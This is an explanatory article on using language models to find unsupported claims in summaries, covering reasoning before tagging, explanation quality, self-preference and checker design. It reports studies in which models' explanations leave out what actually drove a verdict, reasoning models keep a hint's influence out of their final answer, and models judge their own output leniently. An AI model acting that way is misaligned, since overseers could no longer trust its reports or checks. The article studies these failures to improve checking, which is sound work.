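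Reasoning also improved the models' recall on passages about people and things that don't exist. The models have no stored facts to retrieve about an invented person, although finding none could be a clue. Alternatively, reasoning may have made the models more decisive. They answered "uncertain" less often, and because every passage in this part of the test was invented, reporting errors more readily would raise the score.

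Stored knowledge can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4o also benefited when it had the source. Its improvement came from fewer false alarms, perhaps because a paraphrase can look unsupported until the model finds the matching sentence in the article. The comparison between checking with and without a source is indirect, because the studies used different models and different kinds of text.

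### Reasoning before writing

In all these studies, the model reasons about finished text. It can also reason while it writes an answer, which may make any remaining errors harder to detect. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, studied detectors that use signals from the writing process, such as the probability the model gave its own words or the agreement between repeated answers.

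On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, reasoning raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 81 to 92 per cent, but the probability of the chosen answer became a poorer guide to whether it was right. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.76 on MMLU and from 0.86 to 0.77 on a set of science questions.

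Cheng and colleagues explain that a model that has reasoned its way to a wrong answer tends to give that answer a high probability. Part of the drop may occur simply because reasoning corrects many of the easier mistakes, and those that remain may be harder to detect by any method. On the science questions, only about 27 of 1,172 answers were still wrong.

In the broader tests, which included news summaries, methods that compare repeated answers held up better than those that use the model's internal signals or stated certainty. The finding is therefore a reason for caution when a model reasons before writing a summary and the tags depend on its confidence. It is not evidence against reasoning before tagging, because a model can compare the finished summary with the source without relying on those signals.

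## What the written explanation is worth to a reader

An explanation helps a reader check a tag if it quotes the relevant part of the source. Without that quotation, it can make checking worse. In the user study closest to this task, people caught about 40 per cent of the wrong answers when they saw only a model's explanation, and about 80 per cent when they saw passages from the source.

An explanation can misstate the source, or it can describe the source correctly without giving the model's actual reason for choosing the tag. Even an explanation that is right on both counts may not help anyone find a mistake. These possibilities complicate Vakharia and colleagues' suggestion that explanations make answers more interpretable, and so more reliable.

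### Is the explanation correct about the source?

In the invented news item about the Eiffel Tower, the tower reopened on Wednesday, but the summary has Thursday. Suppose a model tags "reopened on Thursday" as supported and explains:

> The article describes a short closure caused by a strike and confirms that the tower reopened later the same week. The date in the summary fits this timeline.

This sounds careful, and the first sentence is even true. But the tag is wrong, and nothing in the explanation would make a reader suspect it. Now suppose the model also has to quote the sentence it relied on:

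> The tower reopened on Wednesday.

The reader can see the mistake at once, whatever the explanation claims.

Models can write justifications like this when they have the source. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, used OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B to extract facts from three articles about threatened animals. They also had it invent plausible wrong answers, then gave it the article again and told it to justify each answer. It sometimes explained why a wrong answer was incorrect, but otherwise it justified the wrong answer as instructed.

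That instruction was unusually leading, but a prompt that asks for the explanation after the tags does something similar.

Models seem fairly good at pointing to the relevant part of a source. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) had GPT-4 summarise doctors' notes, split its summaries into short claims and link each claim to a passage in the note. The task resembles self-review with the source, but the model added links instead of tags. Medical specialists checked 159 links and found 129 completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 wrong. Most of the wrong links were attached to hallucinated claims, which no passage could have matched.

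Even an exact quotation can mislead if it is too short. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model checks the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. One piece of evidence has a headline denying that a professor ever said this. The model's explanation first cites the headline as contradicting the claim, then quotes the words "never generate" and "the energy invested" from the same headline as support. A reader who saw only those words would get the opposite of what the headline means.

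### Does it give the real cause of the tag?

Readers can't tell from the text what caused a model to tag a span, but researchers can change something that shouldn't matter and see whether the answer changes. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) did this with five small open models. The models had the source document, but they chose the better of two summaries instead of tagging spans.

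In the main test, a language model wrote two summaries that paraphrased each other, so neither should be judged better. Two people each compared a sample of 100 pairs and called 94 and 92 of them ties, respectively. The researchers then varied only the labels on the summaries. They showed no labels, labelled the first summary as a language model's and the second as older software's, swapped those labels, or added meaningless official-looking badges.

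They also compared three prompts. One asked for a verdict with a brief explanation. Another told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The third made the judge collect quotations and notes first, without a verdict, then score the summaries from those notes alone. These are the verdicts of Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, on 1,000 pairs, in the order first summary / second summary / tie:

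| Labels | Direct verdict | Criteria | Evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 540 / 460 / 0 | 97 / 63 / 840 | 34 / 29 / 937 |
| First is a language model's | 1,000 / 0 / 0 | 680 / 105 / 215 | 39 / 36 / 925 |
| Swapped | 800 / 200 / 0 | 683 / 107 / 210 | 39 / 38 / 923 |
| Meaningless badges | 960 / 40 / 0 | 540 / 220 / 240 | 39 / 33 / 928 |

With the first two prompts, the labels changed hundreds of verdicts. The summaries hadn't changed, so an explanation that mentions only their quality leaves out part of the cause.

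The effect of the labels is less clear. If Gemma had preferred whichever summary carried the language-model label, swapping the labels should have reversed its choices, but it still favoured the first summary. Perhaps any label pushed it towards that summary, though the researchers say they randomised the order.

For cases where the verdict stayed the same, Tapwal and colleagues also measured whether the explanation was closer in meaning to a description of the label that the swap favoured or to one of the other label. It was closer to the favoured label's description in about 43 per cent of cases for Mistral-7B, 25 to 35 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, and at most 10 per cent for the other three judges. An explanation that ignored the labels could be closer to either description, so these figures mean little without the same measurement for explanations written with no labels.

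The paper also reports a very large change in wording, between 0.75 and 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the published formula, scores this high would mean the two explanations are closer to opposites than to paraphrases, which is hard to believe when both give the same verdict on the same texts. The number may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold.

A test with padding is easier to interpret. When Tapwal and colleagues lengthened one summary with redundant text, between 30 and 55 per cent of the explanations from the direct prompt reflected the padding, for example by describing length as a sign of detail. The range was 48 to 70 per cent with the criteria prompt and 15 to 26 per cent with the evidence-first prompt.

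In this test, giving the judges a list of criteria made them more susceptible. The researchers describe the list as a form of chain of thought, but their published prompt asks for the verdict before the explanation, so the test may provide little evidence about reasoning that comes before the verdict.

Collecting evidence first worked much better, but the main test favored this method because nearly all the pairs were ties. A judge that always answered "tie" would have been perfectly stable too. To show that the method also finds real differences, the researchers would need to run the same label test on pairs in which one summary has a known error. They also report no margins of error.

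### How often reasoning models disclose an influence

Reasoning models write much more before they answer, so they have more room to mention what influenced them. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one pointing to a wrong answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted it as influenced and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The models were answering exam questions, not checking text against a source.

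The models acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of 10,276 cases, or 69.7 per cent. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models didn't consistently acknowledge the hint more often. Across the different hints, the rate was lowest, at 35.5 per cent, for the claim that the model had chosen the answer in an earlier conversation. That is a little worrying for self-review, where the model may be told that it wrote the summary.

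The exact rates depend on how the explanations are judged. A different procedure, which searched for key phrases and sent unclear cases to three other models, gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent. The wording of the hints probably matters too. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8 per cent of the hints in this study, but only 39 per cent in an earlier study that Young cites, which used less explicit hints.

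A reader often sees only the final answer, which usually doesn't mention the hint's influence. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6 per cent of the visible answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young thinks the models suppress the admission, but the prompt asked them to select one answer, and a short answer would not normally discuss a hint.

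If the summary has "Thursday" and the source has "Wednesday", the model is right to tag "Thursday" as unsupported, even if it did so for a bad reason. The real cause of a tag matters more when nobody will check each one, because a tagger that responds to labels or length may fail on the next document in ways its explanations don't reveal.

### Does it help a person check?

Irons and colleagues tested this with 162 people, who each judged 15 extracted answers, about 30 per cent of them wrong. One group had the full article and another had three passages from it, which a keyword search had selected. The third group had only the model's explanation. The last two columns below follow from the published accuracy and acceptance rates, if exactly 30 per cent of the answers were wrong:

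| What people saw | Seconds per answer | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 91% | 74% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 84% | 81% |
| Explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 98% | 40% |

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but the groups made very different kinds of mistakes. People who saw explanations accepted nearly every answer, which works well when most answers are right. They were also no less confident than the others.

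The experiment put explanations at a disadvantage. The researchers told the model to justify every answer, but told participants that another AI would explain whether it thought the answer was right. A model free to disagree would have exposed more of the errors. Still, the participants were in roughly the same position as a reader whose tagger misses an error and then explains why the passage is fine.

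In the study by Warren and colleagues, 208 people decided whether to accept an AI system's verdict on eight claims, and everyone could click to open two pieces of evidence. Explanations did no clear harm here. People accepted 39 per cent of the wrong verdicts with an ordinary explanation, 32 per cent with an explanation of the system's uncertainty and 36 per cent with no explanation, but these differences weren't significant. One participant wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

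Explanations reduced how much of the evidence people read. Without an explanation, 83 per cent of participants opened all the evidence, compared with 55 to 57 per cent of those who had one. Reading less saves time when the explanation is right, but if it leaves out the sentence in the evidence that matters, fewer people will see that sentence.

Other studies have found mixed results. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, both right and wrong. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with a model's help. Explanations raised the share of the model's wrong answers that people overruled from 27.5 to 47.5 per cent, and also made people agree more often with its right answers. Explanations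 may have helped there because LSAT questions contain most of what is needed to answer them, so a reader can check each step on the spot.

The best evidence on summaries concerns links to the source. Kambhamettu and colleagues had 20 people answer questions about medical notes using GPT-4 summaries that contained real hallucinations. When people pointed at a phrase in the summary, the links highlighted the matching passage in the note. People answered 70 per cent of the questions correctly with the links and 12.5 per cent without them, and they took 1.8 minutes instead of 2.9.

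The researchers chose tricky questions, and the percentages are rough because each condition had only 40 answers. Still, the rise from 5 correct answers without the links to 28 with them is unlikely to be due to chance. People without the links got most answers wrong but were about as confident as people who had them.

None of these experiments compared giving people a summary with tagged spans alone to giving them the tags plus an explanation. That comparison would test the 2023 claim directly and be cheap to run. A third group could get tags with source quotations but no explanation, to show whether the model's own words add anything.

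### What makes an explanation checkable

A useful explanation can be very short. For the error in the example, it needs only this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Words in the summary | "reopened on Thursday" |
| Full sentence in the source | "The tower reopened on Wednesday." |
| Difference | Thursday instead of Wednesday |

The quotation should be a whole sentence, because a fragment can leave out a "not" or a "no". Software should check that it matches the source. If a claim is inferred from several sentences, the explanation should quote all of them. For instance, the claim that the tower was closed on Tuesday needs both the sentence about Monday and the one about Wednesday.

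Claims that the summary added are harder to check because the document has no sentence to quote for them. If the summary adds "apologised to visitors", the model can quote the nearest passage, "The operator refunded 4,000 tickets", and state that it found no apology. The reader still has to trust that the model hasn't missed a relevant passage elsewhere in the document. A separate keyword search, like the one Irons and colleagues used, is a partial check that doesn't depend on the model's judgement, though it can miss a paraphrase such as "said it was sorry".

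Passages that the model marks as supported need quotations too. In the example, the model marked Thursday as supported, so a reader who saw evidence only for flagged passages would not have seen the source sentence about Wednesday. Showing every quotation would make the page longer than the summary, but putting each one behind a link avoids that.

The quotations, like other reasoning, need to come before the tags. Even then, a model that does both in a single answer may already favor a tag while it looks for evidence. A stricter method is to use separate requests, one to collect the quotations and the next to choose the tags from the summary and the quotations alone. But if the model misses the sentence about Wednesday in the first request, it can't recover it in the second.

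## Whether models are more lenient with their own summaries

Models often prefer their own summaries to those of others, but that doesn't mean they miss more of the errors in them. Later tests suggest that much of the preference arises either because their own summaries are better or because the cases are difficult to judge. In a 2026 test, 12 models checked their own text for unsupported claims. Three reported clearly fewer than an independent judge found, and six reported more.

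### Why self-review might be worse, or better

A model might misread the source in the same way twice. Suppose the news item about the Eiffel Tower contained this sentence:

> Officials had planned to reopen the tower on Thursday but managed it a day early.

A model that overlooks the last few words will write "reopened on Thursday". If it overlooks them again when it checks the summary, it will judge its mistake to be supported. Kadotani and colleagues had models check false sentences that the models had written on instruction. Their test provides little evidence about repeated misreading, because those errors didn't come from misreading anything.

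A model might also favour its own text, either because it recognises the text or because the text suits its taste.

On the other hand, the model might have information that no other checker has. Before it writes "Thursday", it computes a probability for every possible next word, perhaps 55 per cent for "Thursday" and 40 per cent for "Wednesday". A reader sees only the chosen word. If the model could report its uncertainty, it could mark its own guesses.

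These explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Shared misreading | The model misses errors that came from its own misreading, whoever it thinks wrote the summary. A model that read the source correctly finds them. |
| Favour towards its own text | The model marks less of its own text altogether, so it misses more errors but also raises fewer false alarms. The effect may weaken if someone else appears to be the author. |
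| Access to its own uncertainty | The model finds more of its own errors than another equally good checker would, especially when it tags in the same answer. |

A model might both miss some errors in its own summaries because it misread the source and catch others because it was unsure when it wrote them. Its recall could then be the same on its own summaries as on other summaries.

### The preference for their own summaries

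The best-known evidence that models favour their own summaries comes from *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarised 1,000 news articles from each of the XSUM and CNN/DailyMail collections. Each model then chose between its own summary and one by another model or a person, without being told who had written which. All three preferred their own summaries, most strongly when the alternative was by a person.

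There were no human ratings of which summary was better, but comparing the models' ratings gives some indication of whether they favor their own summaries. Suppose GPT-4 gives its own summaries an average probability of 0.7 of being better than GPT-3.5's, while GPT-3.5 gives its own 0.6 against GPT-4's. If the two models' ratings agreed, these probabilities would add up to 1, but they add up to 1.3. In the experiment, the sum was above 1 for every pair of models.

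This shows that the models favor their own summaries, but not why. A model that rates short summaries highest will probably write short ones and then choose them, even if it doesn't recognize them as its own.

To test whether recognition plays a part, Panickssery and colleagues asked the models which summary they had written. GPT-4 was right 73.5 per cent of the time. After further training on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were right more than 90 per cent of the time. Across the different versions, preference for their own summaries rose linearly with recognition. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing length or counting vowels, followed the same pattern.

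The researchers also labelled the summaries with their sources, sometimes swapping the labels. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labelled as their own. Swapping the labels made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail or for Llama 2.

The models were also unreliable judges. When the two summaries swapped places, GPT-4 reversed its choice in 25 per cent of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58 per cent and Llama 2 in 89 per cent. Averaging over both orders removes the overall bias towards one position, but leaves little real preference to measure in a model that nearly always chooses by position.

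### How much of the preference is earned

A model that writes better answers than other models should prefer its own. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, therefore used mathematics, general knowledge and programming tasks, where they could check which answer was right. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others. The stronger models preferred their own answers more often, and were usually right to. On mathematics problems where only one of the two answers was correct, when Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer, it was right about 97 per cent of the time.

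But when its own answer was the wrong one, the model still chose it in 86 per cent of cases. Both figures can be true because a strong model is seldom wrong. Suppose a model has the right answer in 95 of 100 such pairs, and chooses its own answer in all 95 and in 4 of the other 5. It is then correct in 96 per cent of the cases where it chooses its own answer (95 of 99), yet it has missed 80 per cent of its own mistakes (4 of 5). The second figure matters more for self-review because it covers the cases where the model has made an error.

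Even this may not be favouritism. The questions that a model gets wrong are also the ones it finds hard to judge, so it might be just as likely to accept a wrong answer from someone else. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's losing answer with another model's losing answer to the same question. The judge compared each of them with the same better answer, which gives a simple measure of favour:

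excess = P(judge chooses its own worse answer) − P(judge chooses another model's worse answer)

These are some of the results, in per cent. The figures for another model's answer follow from the other two columns.

| Task | Judge | Chooses its own | Chooses another's | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | Qwen2.5-72B | 62.0 | 42.7 | +19.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | Llama 3.1 8B | 35.5 | 35.2 | +0.3 |
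| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | GPT-4 | 49.2 | 67.0 | −17.8 |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | GPT-3.5 | 46.8 | 69.0 | −22.2 |
| News summaries (XSUM) | GPT-4 | 47.2 | 70.0 | −22.8 |
| News summaries (XSUM) | GPT-3.5 | 50.0 | 69.8 | −19.8 |

The control accounted for 89.6 per cent of the measured self-preference across all tasks and 37,448 comparisons, and about half of the experiments no longer showed a significant effect. Some models, such as Qwen2.5-72B, still favoured their own output.

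The summary rows repeat the 2024 experiment, but the preference disappears. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were even less likely to choose the worse summary when it was their own than when it was another model's. I wouldn't conclude from this that they judge their own summaries more harshly. GPT-5 decided which summaries were worse, and the replacements for GPT-4's came from newer models, including DeepSeek-V3. Two summaries can both be worse than a third and still differ a lot in quality, so the replacements may have been better than GPT-4's own summaries. The samples were also small, at 59 to 173 summaries per row.

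The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning before giving a verdict makes models less lenient with their own work. Chen and colleagues found that it made models less likely to choose their own wrong answers, and that a long chain of thought helped more than a short one. Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit once they applied their control. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-14B's excess was −2.8 points without reasoning and +18.4 with it, although the first figure comes from only 28 cases.

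Research on self-attribution from March 2026 found that models can judge the same output more leniently when the conversation presents it as their own earlier work, so how a summary is presented to the model checking it may matter too.

### Scores for their own summaries

Models don't always favour their own summaries, even when they score summaries one at a time. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) had eight models summarise 150 documents, including news articles, reports and meetings, in English and mostly also in Chinese. Four of the models also scored summaries for faithfulness, completeness and conciseness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored its own summaries higher than the other judges' average, but Llama 3.1 70B scored its own lower.

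This difference could mean that Claude favours its own summaries, or that it scores all summaries generously. To tell which, we would need to know whether it was equally generous to the other models' summaries.

According to the human labels, Claude's summaries were the most faithful in both languages, and Llama's were the least faithful of those by the six large language models. Each model's rating of its own summaries was therefore at least in the right direction. This doesn't explain why the other judges disagreed with those ratings, but calling the disagreement "bias" may be slightly unfair.

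More importantly, preferring a summary is different from missing its errors, and none of the preference experiments measures how many unsupported passages a model would find. Suppose a model's own summary reads well but gives the wrong day, Thursday, for the tower's reopening, while another summary gives the right day but omits the strike. The model could reasonably prefer its own summary and still tag "Thursday". It could also score its own summary low for style and tag nothing.

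### Twelve models audit their own claims

Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) tested something closer to tagging in *The Personalization Mirage*. They gave 12 models three facts about an invented person (for example, a job, a hobby and a pet) and one of six tasks, such as choosing a birthday gift for the person, writing a letter of recommendation or describing the person's home. There were 150 people, so each model wrote 900 responses, one for each person and task.

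In a separate turn, each model then listed the claims it had made about the person and labelled each one as stated in the facts, a natural one-step inference, a stereotype, or without any support. The last two labels count as unsupported. The prompt included the three facts and identified the response as the model's own, so each model was reviewing its own work with the source available.

Claude Opus 4.7, which was not one of the 12, judged the same responses. One person judged 400 of the same claims without seeing its labels, and agreed with it on whether a claim was unsupported in 95 per cent of cases. The table below shows the percentage of claims that were unsupported. The last column is explained later.

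| Model | Self-reported | Judged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0 | 48.7 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.1 | 45.1 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 33.0 | 44.6 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 40.8 | 45.4 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.1 | 41.1 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6 | 35.4 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.2 | 35.1 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 45.4 | 44.5 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.4 | 38.5 | 0.80 |
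| GPT-5.4-nano | 49.0 | 37.6 | 0.61 |
| GLM-5.1 | 49.6 | 40.2 | 0.77 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58.2 | 43.1 | 0.81 |

As a group, the models weren't lenient with their own summaries. On average, they reported 40.1 per cent of their claims as unsupported, and the judge found 41.6 per cent. But the judge tended to find a higher share of unsupported claims in the summaries of models that reported a lower share. The rank correlation between the two percentages is −0.60, where 1 would mean identical rankings and −1 reversed ones.

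With only 12 models, the 95 per cent interval for that correlation runs from −0.90 to +0.06, so there may be no relationship. Much of the correlation also comes from Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, which reported by far the fewest unsupported claims. Among the other ten models, it is only −0.33. It is safer to conclude that a low self-reported rate is not evidence that a model's summaries contain fewer unsupported claims.

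### How a misleading total can go with a useful ranking

The audits were more informative within a single model. Sun and colleagues used the judge's assessments to split each model's responses into a worse half and a better half, then measured how well the self-reported share distinguished the two. Here AUROC is the chance that a response from the worse half has a higher self-reported share than one from the better half, and 0.5 is again no better than guessing.

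The following invented example has a lenient model and a strict model with four responses each. Every cell gives the judged share of unsupported claims, then the self-reported share:

| Model | Better half | Worse half | Average judged | Average self-reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 30 / 5, 40 / 15 | 60 / 10, 70 / 20 | 50 | 12.5 |
| Strict | 20 / 50, 30 / 70 | 50 / 60, 60 / 80 | 40 | 65 |

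The lenient model's responses form four pairs of a worse response and a better one, with self-reported shares of 10 against 5, 10 against 15, 20 against 5 and 20 against 15. The worse response has the higher share in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75, the same as for the strict model. Each model ranks its own responses fairly well, but anyone who compared the two models' average shares would trust the wrong model.

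Sun and colleagues explain their results the same way. Models differ in how readily they label their own inferences as unsupported, and the most lenient call nearly every inference reasonable. That difference doesn't affect AUROC, because adding 30 points to all of a model's self-reported shares wouldn't change their order.

Nine of the 12 models had an AUROC of about 0.75 or more, but this measures how well they ranked whole responses, not how well they picked out their own unsupported claims. The share of unsupported claims also differed greatly between tasks. It was about 58 per cent for descriptions of people's homes and 27 per cent for birthday gifts, so a model could raise its AUROC just by reporting more guesswork whenever it described a home. Calculating AUROC separately for each task would show how well the models rank responses without this advantage.

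Readers also can't calculate precision or recall from the published figures, because the models and the judge listed the claims separately. GPT-5.5 listed about 34 claims per response in its own text, while the judge listed 12.

The models didn't review each other's summaries, so we can't tell whether Qwen3-8B is lenient only with its own summaries or with everyone's. If the explanation about strictness is right, Qwen3-8B would accept unsupported claims in other models' summaries just as readily. The judge could also be biased, since it belongs to the same family as Claude Opus 4.6, which had the second-lowest judged rate.

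Describing a stranger's home from three facts also requires inventing details, whereas writing a summary does not. It might be easier for a model to report guesses that the task forced it to make than to notice a mistake it made by accident.

### Comparing own and other summaries directly

A direct comparison needs at least two models that summarise the same documents and then tag both sets of summaries, with human labels for all of them. Testing only one checker isn't enough, because one model's errors may simply be easier to find. In this invented example, the figures are recall:

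| Checker | Errors in A's summaries | Errors in B's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 50% |
| Model B | 70% | 40% |

On average, the models find 50 per cent of their own errors and 60 per cent of each other's, so recall is 10 points lower in self-review. Model A finds more of its own errors than of B's, 60 per cent against 50, but A's errors are easy to find, and B catches 70 per cent of them.

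Some existing collections contain much of what this test needs, but their published results don't separate it out. *TOFUEVAL* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5-Turbo and two WizardLM models both to summarise dialogues and to check summaries, but its accuracy figures combine the summaries of all five summarisers. Anyone could use the released labels to split the figures by summariser, but the result would be weak. The whole collection probably contains only about 60 faulty sentences by GPT-3.5-Turbo, and the two WizardLM checkers were barely better than chance on any summariser's work.

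The published accuracy figures for FaithBench also combine summaries from different models. Separating the results by summarizing model wouldn't give a fair comparison for the detectors that helped select the passages.

The collection by Min and colleagues looks more promising because four models served as both summarisers and judges, and people labelled every summary sentence by sentence. Researchers could therefore compare each judge's accuracy on its own summaries with its accuracy on the other models'. However, the annotators saw arguments and a tentative label from Llama 3.1 70B before choosing their own labels. If they sometimes repeated its mistakes, Llama would look more accurate than it is.

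### Do different models fail on the same articles?

If models tend to misread the same passages, a second model will miss many of the same errors as the first. Tanaka, Keyaki and Komachi (2026), in *Constructing a Dataset for Hallucination Detection in Japanese Summarization*, provide some evidence on this, although they didn't test any checkers. Six annotators labelled summaries that GPT-4o and two smaller models, Swallow and LLM-jp, wrote of 130 Japanese BBC articles.

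The researchers then calculated the mutual information between each pair of models, which measures how much one model's result on an article reveals about the other's and is zero if the two are independent. The values were between 0.002 and 0.015, so knowing that one model had hallucinated was almost no help in predicting whether another had. This would help cross-review, since a second model would often have understood the article that the first one got wrong.

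But the way the researchers chose the articles could have hidden a connection. They kept an article only if GPT-4o suspected an error in at least one of its three summaries. To see why this matters, imagine 100 articles and two models:

| | B makes an error | B makes no error |
|---|---|---|
| A makes an error | 10 | 10 |
| A makes no error | 10 | 70 |

Here the two models tend to make errors on the same articles. B makes an error in half of the articles where A does, but in only one in eight of the others. Removing the 70 articles where neither model made an error leaves only those where at least one did. B then makes an error in every article where A doesn't, so the models seem to fail on different articles. The real selection was less extreme, because it involved three models and GPT-4o's suspicions were sometimes wrong, but it would have biased the result in the same direction.

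Labelled examples worked well in FaithJudge, which also suggests that models make similar mistakes. But a model that makes one of these mistakes while writing may still catch it while checking, because it can then look for one particular fact.

### Can a model report its own doubts?

If models had useful access to their own uncertainty, it should be clearest when they write and assess a text in the same answer. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (Theron, 2026) tested this on mathematics problems with four open models of 7 to 15 billion parameters. After each step of a solution, the model stated its confidence in that step and in the solution so far. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first error in each faulty solution.

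The models' confidence gave almost no indication of errors. At the step with the first error, their average confidence in the step was between 95.3 and 99.9 per cent. Their confidence in the solution up to that point fell by 10 points or more in 8.7 per cent of cases for Llama 3.1 8B, and in under 2 per cent for the other three models. Among steps at the same position, the AUROC for telling sound steps from faulty ones was between 0.50 and 0.56.

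Theron also replaced the stated confidence at the faulty step with either 10 or 95 per cent and let the model continue. Models corrected themselves more often after the 10 per cent figure, by 3.7 to 22.5 points depending on the model. So they could use a doubt that someone else supplied, even though they hadn't expressed one themselves. But when the low figure wrongly cast doubt on a correct step, the share of problems solved fell by up to 22.8 points.

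A model's stated confidence may poorly reflect what it has computed. These models may write "95%" by default even when the probabilities of their words reflect some doubt, and larger models or ones trained to reason might report that doubt better. The task also had no source document to compare the text with. Still, the task resembles self-tagging, and the results don't support the idea that a model will flag a mistake as it makes it.

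## Setting up a check and testing it on your own documents

A reasonable first step is to send the document and the finished summary to a capable model in a new request and have it quote the source before it tags anything. Published scores are a poor guide to how well this will work on your documents. A test on those documents with human labels is much better, and labelling accounts for nearly all of its cost.

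### Choosing the checker

The simplest option is to check the summary with the model that wrote it, which also means sharing the document with only one supplier. Most of the evidence that models are lenient with their own work is about which summaries they prefer, so it isn't a strong reason to pay for another model. If you already have access to two, the better choice is whichever finds more errors in your own test.

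Checking a summary in a separate request costs more than tagging it in the same answer because the model has to read the document and summary again. In autumn 2026, OpenAI charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Sol. At those prices, rereading a 3,000-token document and a 200-token summary costs about 0.6 cents, and 1,000 tokens of reasoning cost another cent.

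It's unclear how much the separate request helps. In *Cross-Context Review*, one review in a fresh session was barely better than one in the original session. But a repeated review in the original session had an F1 of 21.7 per cent, against 28.6 per cent for the single review in a fresh session. The test didn't involve summaries, but starting a new session for a second review is sensible.

A trained tagger costs little to run but takes more effort to set up. Dong and colleagues have released SOPO in two sizes, and anyone with suitable hardware can run it without sending documents to a supplier. But trained taggers can do much worse on kinds of text they weren't trained on.

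Small classifiers that give the whole summary one score need even less computing, but they can miss a single wrong detail. Zhang, Wang and Meng (2025), in *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model*, compared one with a procedure that looks up evidence in several steps. The classifier took 10 minutes and the procedure about 11 hours. But the classifier caught only 32 per cent of faulty summaries, while the procedure caught 69 or 81 per cent, depending on the version, and raised far more false alarms. The classifier caught more errors when Zhang and colleagues split each summary into segments and scored those separately.

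### One run or several

*ChainPoll* (Friel and Sanyal, 2023) had GPT-3.5 reason about whether an answer contained a hallucination, usually five times, and used the share of "yes" verdicts as a score. The score's AUROC averaged 0.78 across four sets of questions and prompts, compared with 0.67 for the best rival method. Both researchers worked for Galileo, which sells the method.

Repetition alone probably doesn't explain the result. G-Eval, one of the competing methods, averaged 20 runs and reached only 0.58. Its prompts either asked for no reasoning or asked for the verdict before the reasoning. Friel and Sanyal left summaries out of their test because GPT-4 found hallucinations in only 3 per cent of ChatGPT's summaries. With errors so rare, they thought comparing methods would take too much data.

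Voting can also make a tagger worse. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) proves that a majority vote lets fewer hallucinations through if a single run accepts them less than half the time. Many taggers miss more than half of the unsupported text. These are the chances that a passage gets a mark after five independent runs:

| One run | Majority of five | Any of five |
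|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84% | 99.8% |
| 40% | 32% | 92% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 23% |

If the 40 per cent row is an error and the 5 per cent row is a sound passage, a majority vote removes nearly all the false alarms but also lowers recall. Keeping every mark from any run raises recall but adds false alarms. Both effects will be smaller in practice because runs of the same model aren't independent, and it will often miss the same error each time. The large gains from taking the best of several attempts don't apply here, because choosing the best attempt required the human labels.

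*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) found a cheaper way to combine verdicts. It compared GPT-6 Sol with decision models, which write no text and only return a probability for each permitted answer. On 2,675 texts from all three RAGTruth tasks, a majority vote of three decision models was less accurate than the best one alone. Letting the best model decide and passing only its least confident cases to another model raised balanced accuracy from 82.7 to 84.6 per cent. That was slightly more accurate than GPT-6 Sol, at 1 to 3 per cent of its cost.

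Liu and colleagues chose the share of cases to pass on using the same texts they tested on, but choosing it on separate texts lowered the result by at most half a point. They tested the method on verdicts about whole texts, so it might not work as well for spans. The method also needs a useful measure of confidence. Across all the kinds of error in the study, GPT-6 Sol stated a confidence of at least 90 per cent for 69 per cent of its mistakes.

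### Letting the system correct the summary

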